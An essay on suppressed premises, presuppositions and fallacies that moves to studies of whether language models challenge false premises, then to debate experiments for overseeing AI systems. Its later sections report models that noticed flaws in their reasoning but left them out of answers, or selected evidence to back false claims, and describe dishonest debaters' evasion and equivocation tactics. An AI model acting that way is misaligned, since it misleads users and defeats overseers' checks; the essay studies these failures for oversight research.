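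In *suppressed evidence*, the arguer leaves out facts that would weaken the conclusion. Govier gives the example of a chain letter from a logic textbook by Gerald Nosich. Its writer claims that the letter has been round the world ten times and will bring luck to anyone who sends out twenty copies. The writer reports that Constantine Black had twenty copies made and won two million dollars in a lottery, while Doris Merchild didn't believe in the letter and died nine days later. The writer doesn't mention people who threw the letter away and stayed healthy, or who sent out twenty copies and won nothing. A critic should ask the arguer to state the hidden premise that no omitted case would change the conclusion.

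Suppressed evidence cannot make a valid argument invalid, because if *P* entails *C*, then *P* together with any further fact *Q* still entails *C*. But further evidence can weaken an argument that makes its conclusion only probable. "All 400 tests passed, so the program is probably safe" may be reasonable until someone mentions twenty other tests that failed. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap therefore required anyone estimating a probability to use all the relevant evidence they have. Suppressed evidence is different from a suppressed premise. In this example, the suppressed evidence is the twenty failures, and the suppressed premise is that there were no such failures.

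### The argument that there are no fallacies

Several philosophers in the 1970s and 1980s doubted that fallacies exist, or that anyone could prove an argument fallacious. Put together, the considerations about missing premises make a short argument for the strongest version of this doubt:

1. Any invalid argument becomes valid if a critic adds its associated conditional.
2. Charity requires the critic to prefer a valid reading of an argument to an invalid one.
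3. So the correct reading of every argument is valid.
4. A fallacy is an invalid argument.
5. So nobody commits fallacies, and whatever is wrong with an argument is a false premise.

Line 1 is true, but a worthless argument can still be worthless after this repair. Hitchcock tries it on "Two plus two equals four, so Ulan Bator is the capital of Outer Mongolia." The associated conditional counts as true because its second half is true, so adding it gives a valid argument whose premises are all true. But the repaired argument begs the question, because the only way to establish the added premise is to establish the conclusion first. This is a counterexample to line 5, since the argument is bad and has no false premise.

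Hitchcock wanted to call such an argument a *non sequitur*, meaning that its conclusion doesn't follow, and to keep the word "enthymeme" for arguments that a general premise could complete. His test was that an enthymeme's premises and conclusion must share some, but not all, of their content. The example with the sum and the capital fails because the two share no content. "Samantha is trustworthy because she has red hair" passes because its premise and conclusion are both about Samantha, so Hitchcock treated it as an enthymeme with a false assumption about red-haired people.

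The test runs into trouble at both ends. An argument from Ulan Bator's status as a capital to Washington's passes it, because both halves are implicitly about the present time. Some arguments share too much. Hitchcock considers someone who argues that Charles works with graphite because he has black stains on his hands, which people who work with graphite have. Every term occurs at least twice, so generalising over all of them produces the principle

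For any *x*, *F* and *G*: if *x* is *G* and whatever is *F* is *G*, then *x* is *F*

which is false as a matter of logic. A narrower principle, that anyone with such stains works with graphite if all graphite workers have them, is a claim about the world and has some plausibility. Hitchcock admitted that he didn't know how to choose between these treatments. If pressed, he said, he would count even such formal fallacies as enthymemes, which brings him surprisingly close to line 3.

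### Whether charity favours validity

Line 2 is much weaker than line 1. Govier gives an example in reply to Maurice Finocchiaro, who suspected that most fallacies exist only in the minds of the critics who claim to find them. In her example, a speaker expects an autumn election because there is always a lot of government propaganda in the spring before one, and this spring there has been a lot. This makes the same mistake as the argument about fever if it is meant as a deduction, but it is reasonable, if not very strong, as a guess at the best explanation for the propaganda. The charitable reading is therefore the guess, which is still deductively invalid. To make the argument valid, a critic would have to add a premise like "Governments spread propaganda in spring only if they plan an autumn election", which the speaker may well not believe.

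A charitable critic tries to attribute both sensible beliefs and sensible reasoning to the arguer, but these aims conflict whenever the premise needed for validity is absurd. The writer of the chain letter either drew a hasty conclusion from a few anecdotes or believed that a few anecdotes are enough to prove that a letter controls people's luck. It is hard to see why the second reading is more charitable. Allen (1990) reports in *Trudy Govier's Problems in Argument Analysis and Evaluation* that Govier's moderate rule favours the reading on which the claims are most plausible and the inferences most reasonable, but the rule doesn't settle what to do when one reading has the most plausible claims and another has the most reasonable inferences.

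The rule does let evidence about the arguer override charity. Govier points out that the writer of the chain letter wants to frighten people into sending copies, needs them to believe that the letter causes good and bad luck, and offers only the anecdotes as support. A reader who decides that the writer meant something more careful has to ignore most of the letter. Finocchiaro was right, as Govier grants, that textbook authors often interpret their examples carelessly, but this shows only that some accusations of fallacy are false. She also notes that he accuses the textbooks of so many misreadings that he must believe in at least one common fallacy, the *straw man*, in which a critic attacks a distorted version of someone's view.

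Govier's *A Dialogic Exercise* assigns the competing attitudes to two speakers. Charmides is investigating a subject and willingly improves any argument he meets, because he wants to know how good a case there is for its conclusion. Lysis wants to know how well a particular person argued. Line 2 suits Charmides, but asking whether people commit fallacies means asking how well they argued, as Lysis does.

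Gerald Massey reached nearly the same result without relying on charity. A logician can prove an argument valid by translating it correctly into a valid form in one system of logic, but proving it invalid would require showing that no correct translation is valid in any system, including systems nobody has invented. Massey's example was "John took a walk by the river, so John took a walk." The inference is obviously good, but according to Massey nobody could show its validity in standard logic until Donald Davidson translated it as a claim about events. Some argument that now looks invalid might also turn out to be valid under a translation nobody has found yet.

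Govier replies that Massey has shown only that there is no *purely formal* proof of invalidity. People who understand an argument can often tell which features it depends on, and a formal test can then show that it fails. Rolf George thought a verse from John's gospel was a clear case. In it Jesus says that anyone who is of God hears God's words, and that his listeners don't hear them because they are not of God. As stated, the argument is invalid, because people who are not of God might hear God's words too. But George was perhaps too confident. The speaker could easily have believed that *only* those who are of God hear God's words, and with that premise the argument is valid. Deciding whether the verse contains a fallacy or an enthymeme requires knowledge of what the speaker believed, which no logical system can provide.

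### Fallacies in valid arguments

Line 4 is false in both directions. Many good arguments are invalid because they are meant only to make their conclusions probable. Some fallacies are valid, as John Woods and Douglas Walton argued in the 1970s when they took up Hamblin's work. Govier gives an example about indeterminists, who deny that earlier causes fix everything people do. A critic says that indeterminists believe human actions are entirely random. The critic argues that people are not responsible for random actions, yet indeterminists hold people responsible, so their view is inconsistent and therefore false. This reasoning can be made valid, but it is still a straw man if indeterminists don't believe that actions are random.

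The straw man refutes line 4, but someone who accepts line 5 could accept that, since the straw man's fault is a false premise. Begging the question is more damaging, because an argument whose premise is its conclusion is always valid, and its premise may well be true. *The Fallacy of Begging the Question* (Barker, 1976) gives the obvious explanation of the fault, which is that such an argument can't establish a conclusion its audience doesn't already know. Barker also raises a difficulty for this explanation. A circular argument sometimes does help people see that a conclusion is true, perhaps because they only needed some "logical coaching". This suggests that the fault depends partly on the audience. Govier's definition makes it depend entirely on the audience, since she counts an argument as question-begging if it contains a premise they would accept only if they already accepted the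 conclusion. On either view, a critic couldn't find the fault by checking whether each premise is true.

### What deductivists can keep

*Deductivism* is the view that every good argument is valid. Allen distinguishes its literal form, under which most everyday arguments are bad because they are invalid as stated, from its reconstructive form, which adds premises until they are valid. Leo Groarke has been a leading defender of the reconstructive form. It is attractive because a critic can restate any doubt about whether a conclusion follows as a doubt about an added premise, which gives the critic a specific sentence to investigate. As Stephen Thomas puts it in a textbook that Govier quotes, the uncertainty is "driven back onto the total set of basic reasons".

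A reconstructive deductivist can still accept that there are fallacies. "False dilemma" can name the mistake of assuming that there are no other options, and "equivocation" the mistake of assuming that a word has kept its meaning. People make these assumptions repeatedly and often without noticing, so they still fit most of what Govier means by a fallacy. I think we lose nothing by redefining false dilemma this way, because the argument was usually valid once someone wrote out the options.

 

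Karel Lambert and William Ulrich drew the more radical conclusion that the label "*ad hominem*" is useless for judging arguments, since it fits valid and invalid ones alike. An *ad hominem* argument attacks a person instead of the person's view, as in "Jones says that socialism is wrong, and Jones is a rich stockbroker, so socialism is not wrong." This argument becomes valid with added premises linking Jones's wealth to lying and his lying to the falsity of his view. Govier instead faulted the test of validity. Both versions try to discredit an opinion by discrediting its holder, so if only one fails the test, the test does not detect what is wrong with them.

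Suppressed evidence is harder for the deductivist to explain. A critic could make "All 400 tests passed, so the program is probably safe" valid by adding "Any program that passes 400 tests like these is probably safe." If twenty other tests failed, the conclusion is no longer reasonable, but the argument is still valid. The deductivist needs a false premise to explain what went wrong, and so must either restrict the generalisation or add a premise that no other evidence bears on the matter. Nobody can check that added premise by studying the argument, because it concerns whatever evidence the arguer left out.

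Govier complains that honest reconstruction becomes absurdly long. Stephen Toulmin and June Goodfield argued that the chemist Lavoisier helped to create our common-sense ideas about matter, so Voltaire's contemporaries had a different common sense, and we should be suspicious of how obvious it now seems that fire is not a substance. Govier tried to make this argument valid without using associated conditionals or generalising them. She added five premises, including that Lavoisier had not yet changed common sense in Voltaire's time and that what seems obvious depends on common sense, and still wasn't sure she had enough. Few readers would think that Toulmin and Goodfield had left out five premises.

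She proposes instead that the critic identify the argument's type, judge whether it succeeds by the standards for that type, and add a premise only if it is an enthymeme rather than a fallacy. But the dispute is about whether an argument is an enthymeme or a fallacy, and she leaves that to judgment. Allen adds that she never specifies which arguments a critic should make deductively valid, so her own method may sometimes require the same pedantry.

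Walton avoids some of this by looking at how people use an argument in conversation. *Fallacies* (Walton, 1998) describes fallacies as common types of argument that tend to go badly wrong, or that people use as tricks when reasoning with someone else. His wider work gives each common type of argument a list of critical questions. Someone who hears that all 400 tests passed can ask whether the team ran any others. A tester who answers "Yes, twenty, and they failed" has corrected the argument, while one who changes the subject is trying to rely on the premise that there were no other tests without defending it. The listener doesn't have to decide whether that premise was in the argument all along, but does have to think of the question.

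## False premises carried by questions

Asking a question is a good way to expose an unstated premise, but a question can also introduce one. Suppose a manager asks a tester, "When did the team fix the last security flaw?" If the tester gives any date, he or she concedes that the team fixed it. If the team never did, the tester has to reject the premise instead of giving a date.

### How to recognise a presupposition

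Philosophers and linguists call a proposition like this a *presupposition*. A sentence or question takes its presuppositions for granted, and they survive when someone denies the sentence or turns it into a question. Suppose the tester answers with line 1:

1. It was in March that the team fixed the last security flaw.
2. It was not in March that the team fixed the last security flaw.
3. Was it in March that the team fixed the last security flaw?

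Anyone who says one of these lines takes for granted that the team fixed the flaw. Line 1 also implies that the team fixed it before the summer, but lines 2 and 3 don't, so the timing is an ordinary consequence of line 1 and not a presupposition. The denial needs careful wording, because "The team did not fix the last security flaw in March" could be true if the team has never fixed it.

If "last" means "final" rather than "most recent", the manager's question also presupposes that no security flaws remain. A tester who takes it to mean "most recent" could truthfully answer "In March" and leave the manager believing that none remain.

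A single sentence can have a presupposition, but a gap-filler needs an argument because it links the argument's reasons to its conclusion. In the release argument, "All 400 tests passed" presupposes that there were 400 tests, since someone who replies "No, not all 400 passed" still accepts that there were 400. It doesn't presuppose that the tests cover what can go wrong in use, because a listener could agree that all 400 passed and still think the tests worthless.

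Presuppositions are usually easier to find than gap-fillers, because particular words introduce them, such as "when", "stopped", "again" and "the". In the release argument, by contrast, no word points to the premise about coverage.

### The fallacy of many questions

One of Aristotle's thirteen fallacies is treating several questions as one, which later writers call the fallacy of *many questions*. The stock example is asking a man whether he has stopped beating his wife. Whether he answers "yes" or "no", he concedes that he used to beat her. He can avoid this by separating whether he ever beat her from whether he has stopped. The tester can likewise separate "Did the team fix the flaw?" from "When?"

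A question is not itself a fallacy under Govier's definition, because nobody has yet drawn a conclusion. The bad reasoning comes later, when someone treats the answer as evidence for what the question presupposed. For example, a tester who is asked when a fault was repaired might say "In March", and the manager might then tell the board that the tester has confirmed the repair.

Most questions with presuppositions are harmless. If the tester has already shown the manager the repair, asking for the date is fair. Whether the question is unfair depends on what the other person has accepted, which Hamblin's public lists of commitments record. A false presupposition, like a false unstated premise, can also be an honest mistake.

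### Whether the King of France is bald

France has no king, so what should we make of "The King of France is bald"? Bertrand Russell argued in "On Denoting" (1905) that it is false. On his analysis, the sentence makes three claims: that there is a King of France, that there is only one, and that he is bald. With *K* for "is King of France" and *B* for "is bald", this becomes

∃x (Kx ∧ ∀y (Ky → y = x) ∧ Bx)

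which is false because nothing is *K*. "The King of France is not bald" also sounds false, but a sentence and its denial can't both be false. Russell joked that followers of Hegel, who love a synthesis, would conclude that the king wears a wig. His own solution was that the denial has two readings. It can mean that there is exactly one King of France and he isn't bald, which is false. It can also mean that it is not the case that there is exactly one King of France and he is bald, which is true.

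P. F. Strawson objected in "On Referring" (1950) that if someone said in earnest that the king of France is bald, we would point out that France has no king rather than reply "That's false". Strawson thought that such a speaker had said nothing true or false, because without a king the question of whether he is bald doesn't arise. Russell answered in 1957 by imagining a country that bars people from public office if they consider it false that the ruler of the universe is wise. An atheist who took office on the grounds that the statement was neither true nor false would strike most people as rather shifty.

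Intuitions also vary with the sentence. Strawson accepted in 1964 that "The King of France visited the exhibition yesterday" can seem plainly false when the conversation is about who went to the exhibition.

An argument that uses such a sentence as a premise is unsound on either view, since the sentence isn't true. The dispute matters more for how to object. Suppose the manager says, "The flaw the team fixed in March was serious," but the team has fixed nothing. On Russell's view the tester can correctly reply, "That's false," but the manager may think the tester means the flaw was minor. The reply Strawson expected, that the team hasn't fixed any flaw, is more useful because it identifies the false premise.

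### Whether language models object

People often ask language models questions based on false beliefs, and a model that simply answers will reinforce the mistake. Two AI debaters who are asked when something was repaired could do the same if they argue only about the date and not about whether the repair happened, especially if the judge must pick the better of their two answers.

Questions about things that don't exist are the nearest equivalent to the King of France example. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on the user's own device with 110 such questions, and the model made up answers to 69.1% of them. The rates for comparable small models were roughly 42 to 62 percentage points lower.

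A falsehood seems more likely to mislead a model when a question presupposes it than when the prompt states it openly. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested a small model, Minerva-7B, on 25 falsehoods in five framings. The model accepted 18 of them when the question presupposed them, but only 3 when the prompt gave them as premises. Few of its 29 errors across all the framings came from ignorance, since in 25 of them the researchers could read the true answer in the model's internal activity while it gave the false one. The test covered only one small model and 25 facts, but the framings can be compared directly because the facts stayed the same.

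Models also leave more false premises unchallenged when the user is more insistent. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) wrote five queries for each of about 13,000 claims, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence that the claim is true. They tested models from 2025 that write out their reasoning before answering. These models left 26–42% of false claims unchallenged on average, and 37–70% at the most insistent level. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points, and it sometimes helped a model argue for the false claim. In 43% of the 240 failures the researchers read, the model had selected favourable evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented the facts.

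### Critiques with and without a prompt

A model can also overlook a contradiction in the text it is given. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests this with the Premise Critique Benchmark, a set of mathematical problems with deliberate flaws. A model passes if its output contains at least one valid critique, defined as text that identifies a specific flaw in the premises and explains it clearly. A vague warning that something may be wrong doesn't count, and neither does silently working around the flaw.

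They inserted flaws in four ways:

1. They added a premise that contradicts another. One problem puts the share of German books in a library first at 10% and later at 20%.
2. They altered something that follows from several premises and put it back into the problem. In one example, a skein has 364 yards of yarn and Mariah uses a quarter of it, which is 91 yards, but the problem also gives her total as 182 yards.
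3. They gave the model a partial solution containing a mistake and asked it to continue.
4. They showed the model a faulty solution, then asked a related question that didn't concern the mistake.

The 15 models gave a valid critique of 4.0% to 40.5% of the flawed problems when they weren't told to check the premises, and 53.5% to 77.9% when they were explicitly told to. OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 4.0%, the lowest rate, to 74.2%. The models did best on directly contradictory premises and worst on partial solutions.

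The models could evidently find more flaws than they did, and some found a flaw but didn't report it. In the yarn problem, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning returned repeatedly to the contradiction before dismissing the quarter-skein as a distraction. Its final answer gave a total of 364 yards without mentioning the contradiction. Li and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for completing a task more than for criticising it.

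The benchmark doesn't measure how often models object to problems that are sound, so its scores can't show whether the instruction to check made the models more suspicious of everything.

*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) included a control for false alarms, but not for the effect of an instruction. It tested 11 models as shopping and reading assistants. Each model received a customer's history and a catalogue, then a flawed request, such as one for a book with type larger than 12 points when the catalogue didn't list type sizes. The models detected 51.5% of the flaws on average. Two older Llama models detected about 20%, while the other nine, including GPT-5.5, each detected between 53.8% and 60.0%.

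Models had much less trouble locating the flaw. Once a model had detected that something was wrong, its diagnosis scored an average of 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. As a control, Chen and colleagues used 400 pairs of queries, each a sound request and a corrupted version of it. The models objected to only 0.55% of the sound requests but detected the flaw in 49.45% of the corrupted ones. Since they so rarely objected to sound requests, the models could probably object more often without annoying many users.

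### Results for newer models

Some newer models do much better when the premise is absurd. BullshitBench tests models with questions that have nonsensical premises. In the results Arena describes, the share of answers with clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 model configurations, and Anthropic's Claude models took the top eleven places. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every developer accepted nonsense at least half the time before the third quarter of 2025.

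However, a model that detects nonsense can still miss flaws in ordinary requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led BullshitBench with 91% but detected only 58.0% of the flaws in RPCBench, perhaps because a nonsensical question looks odd at once, unlike a request for large print. On Anthropic's own test of false premises, summarised in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the honesty rate was 80.0% for Claude Mythos Preview, 76.0% for Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Later progress is harder to follow because the honesty section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 doesn't cover false premises.

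Detection rates also don't show how clearly a model objects. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) turned exam questions into false statements, such as that sunspots increase every hundred years, and gave them to seven models in five languages. Most of the models, which included GPT-5.5, objected less often when a supposed student or professor asked for reading on the statement than when a user asked whether it was true. They also objected less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than when the user attributed it to a friend.

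The models objected in 65.3% of their replies to the students and professors, but 29.4% of all these replies both affirmed and objected, usually in that order. A study with 300 people suggested that such ambiguous replies may fail to correct a reader's mistake. A benchmark that checks only for an objection would count many of them as successes.

### Premises that are not in the text

In nearly all these tests, the prompt contains the false premise, and the model has to compare it with another sentence, with what the model knows, or with a catalogue. This measures whether the model notices a false premise more than whether it can supply an unstated one. The release argument gives the model nothing to compare, because "All 400 tests passed" is true and no other sentence conflicts with it.

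RPCBench comes closest to testing for an absent premise with its 1,300 *underspecified* requests, which lack information that the assistant needs. In one, a customer asks which of two weight benches is better for heavy lifting and will hold "my weight and the plates I'm using", but doesn't say how much that is. The models detected the problem in 10.0% of these requests, compared with 62.9% of those that contained contrary information or conflicted with it.

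The standard may be too strict in some cases. The catalogue gave one bench a limit of 600 pounds and listed no limit for the other, so a sensible shop assistant might recommend the first without asking anything. But the models often identified these gaps in their reasoning and left them out of their answers. Chen and colleagues could read the reasoning of seven models, and their counts imply that these models identified the gap in about 41% of the underspecified requests. In 73% of those cases, the final answer didn't mention it.

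Even here, the missing item is a fact about the customer, and it is fairly clear from the catalogue which fact would help. The premise about coverage is harder to supply because it links a reason to a conclusion. A direct test would be to give a model the release argument and all 400 test files, none of which has two people saving at once, and check whether its reply includes an unprompted question about simultaneous users.

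## How a debate can bring an unstated premise into the open

Language models rarely point out a missing premise unless asked to. A debate rewards them for looking, because a debater can win by exposing a premise the other side left unstated. But this works only if the other side then has to defend the premise and can't change the subject. *Writeup* describes how Barnes, Christiano and colleagues spent the second half of 2019 at OpenAI looking for rules that would make debaters defend their premises in this way.

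In the experiments, people took the place of AI systems. Two people who understood a physics problem argued about it in front of a judge who didn't. One honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The problems came from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the judge has to decide whether the water level will fall, rise or stay the same when the ice melts.

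The physicists stood in for AI systems because the incentives are similar. A physicist paid according to how good the answers look to a layperson will give lazy and incorrect answers, and training an AI system on people's ratings creates the same incentive, so rules that keep human experts honest might also work on AI systems.

### Why free argument was not enough

Barnes and colleagues first planned only to compare debates with simpler aids, such as a single explanation of one answer. They later set a higher target because they wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage. Under the new target, they wanted judges to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate.

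In the early debates, the two sides took turns writing free-form messages of up to 350 characters. Judges did not reliably find the right answer, even when they were clever, well motivated and spent about an hour on it. The dishonest debaters were good at evasion. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if an iceberg's density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater avoided answering by asking what "varying" meant and adding a new question about something else. Judges soon lost track of which objections each side had answered.

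In an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Barnes described a listener who hears two physicists accuse each other of making a mistake. A listener who doesn't understand the problem can't tell which accusation to pursue, however carefully they listen. The physicists can tell, so the rules of the debate should let them direct the judge's attention.

The dishonest debaters also won by controlling the framework. They broke a problem down wrongly, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters who spent the whole debate attacking this framework did worse than those who got to present their own account. The release argument works similarly. Once the conversation is about how many tests passed, anyone who raises what the tests leave out seems to be changing the subject.

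### From several claims to one dispute

The rules that Barnes and colleagues settled on divide a debate into rounds:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It consists of two to four claims, and together with the statement they support, these must fit into 250 characters.
2. Each debater writes objections to the other's argument. An objection can deny a particular claim, or it can deny that the claims support the conclusion, which Barnes and colleagues call an objection to the structure.
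3. The debater who receives an objection either concedes it or challenges it. A conceded objection becomes part of that debater's own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the topic of a new round, in which both sides write new arguments.
5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection added or without it. Whoever wins this last dispute wins the whole debate.

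The two sorts of objection correspond to Ennis's back-ups and gap-fillers. "The log doesn't record every failure" disputes a back-up, while "The tests could all pass and the program still lose data" points out a gap that a gap-filler would have to close.

The last dispute decides the debate, so a debater can lose by making a single claim that would fail under close inspection. The judge needs to understand only the last disputed claim and enough of the earlier rounds to know what it means.

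Someone has to choose which objection the next round is about. Barnes and colleagues at first left the choice to the dishonest debater, as a deliberately hard test. Choosing at random between the two sides' preferences was fairer, but Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, found that a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question and prolong the debate for ever. They therefore deducted a small part of a debater's score for each choice. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can choose several times and regain the lost points by winning, while a dishonest debater searching an argument that has no mistakes never regains them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) instead gives the choice to the debater who made the argument, which is meant to deal with false steps that neither side can find.

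### True claims with a misleading implication

Narrowing a debate to one claim can protect a bad argument. If every stated claim is true and the next round has to be about one of them, the honest debater will lose whichever one they pick. The release argument has this form, since the team ran 400 tests and all of them passed.

The first debate rules allowed objections to an argument's structure. Barnes and Christiano later built such objections into every round by adding a question: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" A debater who accepts all the other side's claims can choose this question as the topic of the next round and argue that the claims don't support the answer.

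Asking the tester why passing these tests makes the program safe is useful because no one has to decide which premise is missing, or whether the tester ever had it in mind. Any reason the tester gives will be a new stated claim, open to objection. If the tester can't give one, the judge will see that.

Each new argument about whether the premises support the conclusion depends on a link between its own premises and conclusion, which can be questioned in turn. This is the regress in Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". The limit on the number of rounds stops it, and the judge then has to decide without further help whether the last link holds.

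*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theoretical protocol in which all sides agree, before the debate begins, on a rule that computes the answer to a question from the answers to smaller questions. The rule might be that a claim is true if all its supporting claims are true, or if most published papers on the topic support it. People must be able to check easily that the rule suits the way a debater has divided the question, and a debater whose division fails this check loses at once.

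This makes the link explicit, but the agreement itself may contain a false premise. Suppose everyone agrees that a program is safe if it passes all its tests. The false premise is then part of the rules, and the debaters can argue only about whether the tests passed. The paper's proofs exclude this case by assuming that whenever a division of a question into smaller ones passes the check, correct answers to the smaller questions give the correct answer to the original. In the release argument, that assumption holds only if somebody has already noticed that the tests might not cover everything that matters.

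### Words that change their meaning

A debater can also hide a false premise in an ambiguous word. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a debate in which the dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The debate narrows to the claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The dishonest debater supports this by saying there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10.

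Each of these claims sounds right to a judge who reads it alone. The trick lies in the word "between", which doesn't say whether the end points count. No consistent reading makes the argument work:

| Do the end points count? | Primes between 0 and 5 | Primes between 5 and 10 | The fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both count | 2, 3, 5 | 5, 7 | Both claims are true, but they count 5 twice |
| Only the upper one | 2, 3, 5 | 7 | The second claim is false |
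| Only the lower one | 2, 3 | 5, 7 | The first claim is false |
| Neither | 2, 3 | 7 | Both claims are false |

The argument relies on the unstated premise that the two claims use "between" in the same sense and that their ranges don't overlap. In a debate, the honest side has to attack one part at a time, and the dishonest side can wait to see which part is attacked before explaining what "between" meant. It can then count 5 as "between 5 and 10" when defending the second claim, but exclude it when defending the addition.

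The physics debates had the same problem, with less clearly defined words. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but no increase occurs. The honest debater could explain this, but not reliably within a short character limit to a judge who already found displacement confusing.

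The remedy is *cross-examination*. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater at that point. The opponent can later question the copy, which has no access to anything that has happened since, and quote its answer to the judge. In the debate about primes, the honest side asks its opponent's copy to define "between 5 and 10" with the signs <, > and =. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the definition that would help its side. It answers "more than 5 and at most 10". The honest side then objects to the second claim, and the judge only has to look for primes among the numbers from 6 to 10.

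If the copy had counted 5 in both ranges, the honest side would have objected to the structure. If a copy answers at random, the opponent can ask the same question about ten times and show the judge two conflicting answers. Questioning the copy is like the usual test for equivocation, except that the debater is the one who has to fix the meaning, and must do so before knowing which choice will help.

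Barnes told Filan that she had first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need. She gave this up as hopeless because an opponent can always ask about something the list doesn't cover. Questioning a saved copy of the debater has nearly the same effect, since the debater must be ready to state any of its assumptions but only has to state the ones somebody asks about.

When asked whether it accepts a claim, a debater may still avoid committing itself by answering that the claim is badly framed and neither true nor false. Barnes and colleagues replied that it can't rely on that claim later, because the opponent will quote the refusal. They were hopeful about this but thought that a mix of evasion and inconsistency might defeat it. They also suspected that the game has no stable best strategy, because a dishonest debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent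 but predictable to its own copies, and the opponent is also a copy.

In the mathematical version of debate, cross-examination expands the class of problems a limited judge can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes all of PSPACE and probably more. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

People can't be copied, so the experimenters needed substitutes for copies. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can take the debate back to the point where the ambiguous word first appeared and continue from there. In another, each debater has a teammate who sees the debate only up to the statement in question and has to answer on the debater's behalf, which rewards debaters for leaving clear notes about what they mean.

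### Better answers instead of true ones

In the later version, judges decide which of two answers to a question is better, rather than whether a claim is true. Barnes and Christiano made the change because people disagree about when to call a claim true. Their example is "The King of France is bald". To mark that sentence true or false, a judge would first have to choose between Russell's and Strawson's accounts of it. But a judge comparing answers can prefer "France has no king" to "He is bald" without making that choice.

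The change also gives a debater a way to reject a false presupposition. Suppose one side's argument includes the question "When did the team fix the last security flaw?" and the answer "In March". The other side may propose "The team hasn't fixed it" as the answer instead. But if nobody proposes that answer, the debate will be only about the date.

Comparison causes trouble when the answers are probabilities. Barnes and Christiano consider a dishonest debater who puts the chance that something is true at 99.99% when the honest figure is 98%. The thing will turn out to be true 98% of the time, and each time the exaggerated answer will look better. They therefore score debaters by how strongly the outcome favours one answer over the other. With natural logarithms, the exaggerator gains ln(0.9999/0.98), about 0.02, when the thing is true and loses ln(0.02/0.0001), about 5.3, when it is false.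 On average this comes to

0.98 × 0.02 − 0.02 × 5.3 ≈ −0.09

so exaggeration no longer pays. The rule suits the tester who means only "very probably safe". The difference between 98% and 99.99% amounts to an unstated premise that almost nothing outside the tests can go wrong, and the score makes a debater pay for assuming it.

Sometimes the original question is ambiguous. The experimenters let debaters consult a *question-definer*, a person who explains what the problem means without seeing the debate or knowing the answer. In a debate about the release, this person could say whether "safe" means the program never crashes or never loses a customer's work.

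### The release argument under these rules

Suppose an AI system, Alice, argues that the program is safe to release, and another, Bob, disagrees. The judge is a manager with ten minutes to spare.

Alice claims that the team ran 400 tests and that all 400 passed. Both claims are true, so Bob gains nothing by denying them. He objects to the structure of her argument instead, because a program could pass these tests and still lose data when two people save at once. If Alice concedes this, it becomes part of her argument, and the manager will have to decide whether a program that may lose data is safe. She challenges the objection, so the next round is about whether passing the tests supports her answer.

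Alice now needs a reason, so she writes, "The tests cover normal use." The premise about coverage is now in the transcript, but it is vague. Bob asks a copy of Alice, saved at that moment, whether normal use includes two people saving the same file at once. If the copy says no, he can accept her claim and argue that covering "normal use" in this narrow sense doesn't make the program safe, because customers share files all day. If it says yes, he can attack the claim itself. The copy says yes, and Bob objects that none of the 400 tests covers that case.

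Bob can't go through 400 files in 250 characters, but he doesn't have to, because Alice can refute him with a single example and has every reason to produce one if it exists. She names test 212, which has two users. The manager opens the file, sees that the second user saves an hour after the first, and decides in Bob's favor without reading the other 399.

In a free-text debate, Alice could have responded to the first objection by describing how demanding the tests were. The structured rounds kept her on the point, and the question to her copy stopped her from redefining "normal use" afterwards.

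The verdict awards the debate to "not safe", but the manager has learned only that Alice's argument was bad. The program might still be safe. An honest Alice who knew that it was safe would have needed a better argument, perhaps that the program locks a file while somebody is saving it. Debate is supposed to give her a reason to find that argument, but the manager can't tell from one verdict whether she looked for it. Barnes similarly told Filan that a transcript is convincing only to someone who assumes that the debaters played well and that the unchallenged answers were correct.

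### Where the rules can fail

Bob won because he knew about simultaneous saving. If Alice and Bob are copies of one model, they may share the same blind spots, and if neither knows about simultaneous saving, neither will mention it. The instructions to the judge make this worse. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater is entirely honest, and therefore to accept anything both debaters agree on. A judge who follows these instructions will accept a false premise that both debaters believe.

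The physics debates could not reveal much about this danger, because the experimenters chose problems that their debaters understood deeply. They dropped a question about slinkies, the coiled-spring toys, after finding videos of what happens but nobody who could explain it. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes invited outsiders to try to win dishonestly. She expected the honest side to win only if its debaters understood why their answer was good and had practised. These debates therefore tested whether debaters can bring out a premise they already know to be false. The tests were also informal. The experimenters mostly played the debates among themselves and changed the rules when something went wrong, and neither write-up gives a success rate for the finished rules.

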